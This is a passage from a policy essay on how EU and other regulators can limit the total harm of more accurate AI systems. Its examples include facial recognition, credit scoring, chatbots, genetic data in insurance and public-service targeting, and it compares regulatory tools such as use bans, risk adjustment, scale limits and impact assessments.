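Developers also have to decide what a system should be robust against. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this depends on the use. Designers of a self-driving car must guard against sabotage, for example, but sabotage may matter little to a scientist forecasting the spread of a virus. Article 15 sets only general aims. Tamponi and colleagues found that the one international standard on robustness that Europe had adopted covers only neural networks and gives little more than an overview of test methods. Because of copyright, the standard isn't freely available, so outsiders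 can't easily check what a developer has complied with.

Robustness rules distinguish natural disturbances, such as noise or a change in the surroundings, from deliberate attempts to mislead a system. Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that people who try to mislead a system are not always in the wrong. A burglar hiding from a shop's camera and a protester hiding from a government's camera pose the same technical problem, so a defence that works against one also works against the other. Governments can use such defences to suppress dissent. The defences can also block outside researchers who probe a system to learn how it behaves, in which case greater robustness makes the system less verifiable.

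The counterargument is that fragile systems harm bystanders. A camera that works badly in poor light may miss the right person or match the wrong one, who was probably not trying to hide. Somebody could also trick a fragile system into implicating an innocent person. Fragility protects only people with the skill and motive to deceive a system, including dangerous people.

Article 15 covers both accidents and inputs designed to make a model err. Even a law that covered only accidents would in practice require some resistance to concealment, because software can't distinguish a face partly covered by accident from one partly covered on purpose.

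Albert and her co-authors show that a robustness rule can help an oppressive user as much as a responsible one. They don't show how often people escape surveillance by deceiving a system, so we can't tell from their argument how much protection robustness takes away. Limits on who may go on a watchlist, and on where the police may use the cameras, would protect every protester, including those who don't know how to hide. Where no such limits exist or a government ignores them, being able to deceive the system may be the only protection left. Making a system harder to deceive can also harm people in credit. In the earlier model of gaming, a lender that makes its score harder to game also makes honest borrowers spend more to qualify.

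### Chatbots and misplaced trust

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so most chatbots face demands for accuracy mainly from data protection regulators. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) illustrates the reason for these demands with two cases, in which ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children and an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight.

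Even so, Li and colleagues argue that rules centred on factual accuracy can make matters worse, which they call the accuracy paradox. As a chatbot's average accuracy rises, people assume each answer is reliable and check less, so the remaining errors do more damage. Li and colleagues also object that accuracy tests miss answers that mislead without stating anything false, such as a one-sided argument or a paid product recommendation. They cite a user who said ChatGPT suggested a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi, which an OpenAI engineer attributed to a hallucination, or invented answer.

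Whether a more accurate AI leads people to believe more falsehoods depends on how carefully they checked its answers before it improved. In the table, a chatbot goes from 100 wrong answers per 1,000 to 40.

| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors that users catch | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users, before | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Careful users, after | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Trusting users, before | 100 | 10% | 90 |
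| Trusting users, after | 40 | 0% | 40 |

The paradox appears among careful users, who check less and end up believing twice as many wrong answers. Trusting users already checked so little that they gain even if they stop checking altogether. The argument is therefore most plausible for lawyers, doctors and others whose work requires them to check, and weakest for casual users. If people also ask a better chatbot more questions, the number of wrong answers they believe could rise in either group.

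The evidence for the paradox is thin. Li and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and cite other research for its individual steps. They cite work by Klingbeil and colleagues on reliance on AI to support the claim that accuracy leads to excessive trust, but they don't estimate how quickly checking declines as accuracy improves. They also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 percent of cases. This is evidence that chatbots can persuade people, but it isn't evidence that a more accurate chatbot does more harm than a less accurate one. A direct test would give similar people chatbots with different error rates and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

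Li and colleagues want developers to keep improving accuracy, but they also recommend adding other safeguards. For example, a chatbot could indicate how uncertain it is, so that people would know when checking is worth the effort.

### The case for testing and logging

The main defence of these rules is that without tests and logs nobody could find or prove most of the harm. A borrower who suspects that her score is wrong has little evidence unless the bank has kept a record of what went into it. She also cannot tell from her own refusal whether people like her are refused at an unfairly high rate.

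Experience in British policing supports this defence. Laboratory tests gave forces a reason to avoid the lower thresholds, and the Metropolitan Police's own records revealed the racial imbalance in its false alerts and the misreported arrest figure. These records came from English courts and police policy, not the AI Act, but verifiability rules are meant to secure this kind of evidence.

Tests mainly reveal errors, but total harm also depends on how many people a system affects and what a correct result does to them. The Act's biometric logs could help an authority estimate the number of people, since they must record when each use began and ended, and the authority could combine those hours with counts of passers-by. Article 12 sets no comparable minimum for credit scoring, so a bank could keep logs good enough to trace a faulty decision without making it easy to see how many people its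 new model had moved to a higher interest rate.

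## How regulators can respond

An accuracy rule can increase total harm through a series of steps, and regulators can interrupt the process at any of them. Most of their tools govern what an organisation does with a prediction rather than how accurate the prediction is, so these tools can work alongside an accuracy rule.

| Tool | How it interrupts the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banning a use or a kind of data | Organisations can't apply the better system to that purpose | The AI Act's prohibited practices, bans on genetic data in life insurance |
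| Payments between insurers | Finer sorting no longer changes what a customer pays | Dutch and Swiss health insurance |
| Limits on scale | Use can't grow as accuracy improves | The AI Act's conditions for live facial recognition |
| Impact assessment | Somebody looks for harm before use begins | Article 27 of the AI Act |
| Spending on access | The authority buys more help instead of more accuracy | Calculations for German jobseekers |
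| Capping accuracy | Systems stop improving | Proposals only |

### Deciding whether to allow a use

Regulators who set accuracy rules usually assume that the system will be used. The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this is typical of risk regulation, which manages a technology's dangers through tools such as tests and impact assessments. Lawmakers who choose this approach tend to fix a technology so that it can be used, and seldom consider whether it should be. Risk regulation also works best on harms that are easy to count, such as false alerts, and badly on harms such as the unease of a passer-by whom a camera correctly does not flag.

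For a short list of practices, the AI Act decides whether AI may be used at all before it regulates accuracy. Its bans on these practices have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. The accuracy duty will take effect much later.

One prohibited practice is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them worse in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* give the example of a life insurer that obtains a customer's spending records from a bank and lets an AI system recommend a refusal or a higher premium. The ban applies regardless of how accurately the system predicts deaths. By contrast, a car insurer may charge a driver more when a device in the car records speeding,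 provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. Lenders may score applicants on income and expenses, but a separate European law on consumer credit bars them from using data from social networks, even if it would make the score more accurate.

The Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The reason given in its preamble is that people should be judged on what they actually do. Police may still use AI to help assess a suspect when verifiable facts already link him to a crime, but the Act classifies such systems as high-risk.

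The European Union's July 2026 amendment added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A better system does more harm here, because a more realistic image does more damage to the person in it. A developer breaks the ban if the system exists to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable result that users can easily reproduce and the developer has no reasonable safeguards against it.

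The main objection to banning particular uses of AI is that society loses useful systems. Suppose a profiling tool names 1,000 people, of whom 200 would commit a burglary, and a police visit would stop half of those 200. The visits prevent 100 burglaries and put 800 innocent people under suspicion. A better tool might name only 500 people, including the same 200, and so prevent as many burglaries while putting 300 innocent people under suspicion. The ban applies to both tools, so society loses more from it as prediction improves. Supporters of the ban accept that loss because they think nobody should face suspicion for a crime they haven't committed. People who care only about total harm will want to know how good the tool is before they agree.

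The boundary of the social scoring ban is also uncertain. If spending records predict early death well, the life insurer will argue that they are relevant, and a more accurate model will strengthen that argument. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur stresses that authorities must assess each case on its facts. There is little evidence yet on how much harm the bans have prevented, partly because there are no records of systems that were never built.

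### Banning genetic data from life insurance

Lawmakers can also allow a use but forbid a kind of information. Genetic tests are the clearest case, because an accurate result can harm people who never take the test. *Australia's genetic discrimination ban*, from the Progress Educational Trust, explains that an Australian who learned she carried a risky variant could face a higher life insurance premium, an exclusion or a refusal. Fear of this might lead someone to avoid the test and miss life-saving treatment. Since 8 October 2026, Australia has barred life insurers from using genetic results that predict future disease, though they may still consider existing diagnoses and family history.

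In 2020, Florida became the first American state to bar life insurers from using genetic information in underwriting. Prince (2026), in a letter for a hearing of American insurance legislators, reports little evidence that such bans have raised premiums. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because people keep life insurance for decades and few buyers yet know much about their genes.

The strongest objection is adverse selection. Born (2019), in *Genetic Testing in Underwriting*, argues that if customers know their results and insurers can't use them, some high-risk people will buy more cover and raise its cost for everyone. The size of the increase depends on how many people have strongly predictive results. Suppose a policy pays €100,000 on diagnosis of a serious illness. Most customers have a 0.5 percent chance of claiming in a year, but carriers of a certain variant have a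 2 percent chance. If carriers learn their status and buy twice as much cover, the price rises.

| Carriers per 1,000 customers | Price per policy if nobody knows | Price if carriers double their cover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €530 | €559 |
| 200 | €800 | €1,000 |

With 20 carriers, the price rises by 5 percent and few people would notice. With 200, it rises by 25 percent and non-carriers pay twice their expected claims, which might lead many of them to leave.

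Forecasts differ mainly in which of these situations they assume. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban* (2012), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, concluded that too few people held relevant results for a ban to affect the market perceptibly, but warned that this could change as genetic information spread. The Society of Actuaries (2018) found that earlier estimates varied widely with methods and assumptions. Its own model of the American market focused on insurers' claim payments and left out other cash flows, such as premiums.

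The newest concern is the polygenic index, a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Almost anyone can get a score, whereas only a minority carry any single high-risk variant. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér study how much adverse selection these scores could cause in critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis, and note that researchers disagree about the amount. A ban that is harmless today could therefore become expensive if cheap, accurate scores reach customers.

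Bans on data can also backfire when decision-makers fall back on a cruder guess, as happened when Chile deleted default records. For example, an insurer that can't consider genetic test results may rely on family history instead. A woman who tested negative for her mother's hereditary disease could then pay for a risk she doesn't have.

### Making prediction serve the pool

A regulator can let prediction improve while changing who receives the money. The Netherlands and Switzerland require residents to buy basic health insurance from competing insurers. Insurers must accept every applicant and can't charge sick people more for the same policy. Risk adjustment moves money between the insurers.

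Suppose members cost €3,000 a year on average, and each pays that as a premium. Anna's predicted cost is €2,000, so her insurer pays €1,000 into a common fund. She then develops a chronic illness, and her predicted cost rises to €7,000. If insurers set prices by risk, her premium would rise by €5,000. Under risk adjustment, her premium stays at €3,000, and her insurer stops paying €1,000 into the fund and receives €4,000 from it.

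In this system a more accurate score protects Anna. If the formula used only age and sex, her insurer would collect €3,000, spend €7,000 and have good reason to want her to leave. Swiss insurers had this problem for years, because their formula used little besides age and sex until 2012. It has since added earlier hospital stays and, from 2020, the use of medicines. The objection to accuracy rules is reversed here, because better prediction gives insurers less reason to avoid sick people.

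For this to work, cover must be compulsory, to keep healthy people in the pool. The formula must also predict about as well as insurers' own models, or insurers can still pick profitable members, as private Medicare plans did. Where a market can't meet both conditions, a narrower scheme may still help, such as Flood Re, which is funded by a levy on British home insurers.

The strongest objection is that insurers will game the formula, since each recorded illness brings them money. Designers can make this harder. The Dutch formula generally counts a medicine only if the patient received more than 180 daily doses in the previous year, so a single prescription earns the insurer nothing. Insurers still have a reason to push a patient from 170 doses to 190. Swiss insurers pay each other instead of drawing on the Treasury as American plans do, so an insurer that exaggerates its members' illnesses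 takes money from its rivals, which have a strong reason to complain. Gaming wastes money and distorts care, but it doesn't make Anna pay more because she fell ill.

### Limiting scale

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. Limiting the number of uses therefore limits total harm at any error rate, even when people disagree about how much harm a correct use does.

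The AI Act limits how police may use live facial recognition. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police must consider the harm that would follow from not using the system, and the consequences, including their scale, for the rights of everyone concerned. National law must limit when and where police may use it and whom they may look for. In England, the judges in the Bridges case refused to multiply a negligible effect by the number of passers-by, so a limit based on the total effect would probably have to come from legislators there too. The British government's planned watchdog could enforce such a limit.

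The Metropolitan Police's log can be used to estimate roughly what a cap on deployments might do. The force's 295 deployments in 2026 each scanned about 15,800 faces and led to about five arrests on average. A cap of 100 deployments over the same period would have meant about 3.1 million fewer scans and, at the average rate, about 1,000 fewer arrests. The actual reduction in arrests would probably be smaller, because officers would drop the least productive locations first. Regulators could also cap the size of the watchlist. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of names, cutting the list from 18,600 to 5,000 would remove nearly three-quarters of false matches with no change to the software.

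Opponents of caps object that any number is arbitrary, and that a force which reaches its limit in November would have to stop scanning for wanted people in December. An exception for emergencies would deal with the worst cases, though police could apply it too broadly. London's records don't show how officers would adapt, because the force has never worked under a cap. A likely benefit is that senior officers would have to choose where to scan by comparing the arrests they expect with the number of people they will scan.

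### Assessing the effect on a population

Some organisations will have to look for harm before they start. Under *Article 27*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses high-risk AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, each must write a fundamental rights impact assessment that covers:

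- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to the supervising authority and update them when the facts change. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's amendment lets organisations meet part of the duty by citing the relevant pages of an existing data protection assessment. This reduces paperwork, but data protection assessments usually cover the handling of personal records rather than changes in premiums.

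The impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must state how often the organisation will use the system and whom it will affect, which is most of the information needed to estimate total harm. But the article doesn't require that estimate. A bank need not compare the new system with the old one or count the people who will pay more because the system correctly rates them as higher risk. The article also sets no level of harm at which the bank must abandon the system, and it doesn't cover car insurers or most private employers.

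Each organisation assesses only its own use of AI. Suppose ten banks adopt new models, and each model refuses 3 percent of applicants whom the bank used to accept. Every bank can truthfully report that people it refuses may apply to nine others. But if the models rely on similar data and refuse the same people, 3 percent of applicants can't borrow from any of the ten. Only an authority that sees all ten banks can find this out. British regulators took this wider view when they banned loyalty pricing. They studied prices and costs across the whole market, then checked the results three years later.

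Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose making welfare a core criterion for judging learning systems, alongside the usual technical ones. They define welfare as the average benefit to the people affected, weighted by how much society wants to prioritise each person. Suppose a new score saves 80 people €50 each and costs 20 poorer people €150 each. The total gain is €1,000. If a regulator counts each euro twice for the poorer group, the change becomes a loss of €2,000.

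One difficulty is that somebody has to choose the weights. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones, and a weight hidden in a spreadsheet would be an example. Rosenfeld and Xu reply in effect that accuracy already involves weights, because a rule that maximises correct predictions values each one equally, whoever receives it. If a legislature writes its weights down, voters can at least argue about them. Estimating the benefits is harder, because a regulator must predict how rivals and customers will respond.

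### Spending on access instead of accuracy

When a public service uses prediction to decide whom to help, it can spend its next euro on a better model or on more places. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from slightly wider access ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

In his simplest model, the ratio is roughly γ/α, where α is the share of people the programme can reach and γ is the square root of the share of variation in outcomes that its predictions explain. Suppose a tutoring scheme reaches 5 percent of pupils and its predictions explain 4 percent of the variation in how much pupils benefit. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 4, so the scheme should add places unless a small increase in α costs more than four times as much as an equal increase in γ.

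Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) applied the idea to German records covering 274,515 jobseekers in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. They trained a model on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells that began in 2015. The model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

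Out of 1,000 new jobseekers, about 150 will become long-term unemployed. Screening the 100 people the model ranks as most at risk finds 42 of these 150, and screening 250 finds 84. The table uses the same study's simplified bell-curve formula to compare this model with a better one. The formula gives a somewhat lower starting point than the real data.

| | People screened | Long-term unemployed found |
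|---|---|---|
| Model explains 15% of variation | 100 | 35 |
| Same model, twice as much screening | 200 | 60 |
| Model explains 25% of variation | 100 | 43 |

Interviewing another 10% of jobseekers finds 25 more people, about three times the 8 found by raising the model's explained variation by ten percentage points. If an interview costs €100, the extra interviews cost €10,000 per 1,000 jobseekers. The more accurate model is better value only if it costs less than about €3,000 per 1,000 jobseekers.

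Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that better prediction matters most when a model is nearly useless, or when it is nearly perfect and the service has just enough places for everyone in need. Most public programmes fall in between. The researchers also tested a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. It found 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model did. An agency could make up the difference with extra interviews and keep a tool that its own staff and outsiders can check.

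This approach interrupts the chain at its start, because the authority no longer demands more accuracy than is worth paying for. Its most important limit is that Perdomo's results, as he says, hold where most people benefit from the intervention, and not where it may harm them. Doubling the number of interviews at a job centre does little harm to someone who would have found work anyway, but doubling police searches harms innocent people. A finance ministry will also object that interviews cost money every year, while a better model may need one large payment. However, improving the model usually means collecting more data about everyone it covers, which reduces their privacy and also costs money.

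Waiting for better data can do harm. Suppose that out of 100 families behind on rent, ten have a 50 percent chance of eviction each month, and the city has ten housing vouchers. If it acts now on rough data, it may pick out six of those ten families. If it waits two months for perfect data, it will identify all the high-risk families still in their homes, but only two or three of the ten will be left. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that this can happen more generally. Predictions about each individual improve with time, but the people who were easiest to recognise as high-risk drop out first, and the rest are harder to rank. Early action does better when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

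### Capping accuracy

The most direct response would be to limit accuracy, as Acemoglu and colleagues considered for AI advice, but such a limit would be hard to write into law.

A cap on accuracy is easy to evade. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a company that uses the majority answer is right about 90 percent of the time, even though each model complies with the cap. Developers could also make a model perform worse during testing. Companies have a reason to show their best results when regulators enforce a minimum, but a cap gives them a reason to hide those results.

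A cap on accuracy also lets the developer decide who bears the added errors. Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of people, and the law allows only 80 percent. The developer can comply by keeping 90 percent accuracy for a majority group that makes up 80 percent of the population and letting accuracy for everyone else fall to 40 percent. The same model may also serve both a useful purpose and a harmful one, as when a hospital and an insurer both predict heart attacks, and a cap would make it less accurate for both.

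Regulators can get much of the same protection by limiting what a prediction may change. Under the Affordable Care Act, American health insurers may charge older adults at most three times what they charge young adults for the same plan. An official can check this from a price list without testing any model. If healthy people are free to leave, a narrow enough limit brings back adverse selection, so limits work best with subsidies or compulsory cover.

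### Questions for a new health insurance score

Suppose an insurer in the European Union sells voluntary top-up health cover to 100,000 people for €1,200 a year each. It has built a score that predicts next year's claims from past claims, prescriptions and supermarket loyalty cards. It wants to use the score to set premiums and to invite people for check-ups. A regulator could work through these questions in order:

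1. What decisions will the insurer base on the score? There are two, and the regulator should judge them separately, because the same prediction can raise a sick woman's bill or get her treated earlier.

2. Does the law rule out any of these decisions, or any of the data? The loyalty-card records resemble the bank records in the European Commission's example of social scoring. The insurer should probably have to leave them out of its premiums, even if the score becomes less accurate.

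3. What happens to people if the score is right? Suppose it correctly splits customers into 80,000 who cost €800 a year and 20,000 who cost €2,800. If premiums follow, the first group saves €400 each and the second pays €1,600 more. If a quarter of the second group then gives up its cover, €14 million of expected medical bills a year become uninsured.

4. What happens if the regulator refuses? Healthy customers may leave a policy that charges them €400 more than they cost, especially if rivals use similar scores. The single price leaves fewer expected bills uninsured as long as fewer than 17,500 of the 80,000 healthy customers go. The regulator needs an estimate of that number, and any restriction should apply to every insurer in the market.

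5. Can the insurer use the score without putting the whole cost on the people it identifies? The best protection is compulsory cover with payments between insurers, but that takes an act of parliament. In the meantime, the regulator could, if the law allows, limit the highest premium to one and a half times the lowest. If everyone stays, healthy customers would then pay about €1,090 and the others about €1,640, an increase of €440 instead of €1,600.

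6. How accurate does the score have to be for the uses that remain, and for whom? For check-ups, the regulator can ask whether more invitations would find more illness than a better score would. For premiums, it should look at the errors for each group of customers as well as the average, since a healthy customer whom the score wrongly puts in the expensive class pays €550 too much.

7. What would make the regulator stop it? The insurer could report every three months how many people moved to the higher premium and how many of them left. If more than, say, 2,000 leave in the first year, the single price returns until the insurer can explain why.
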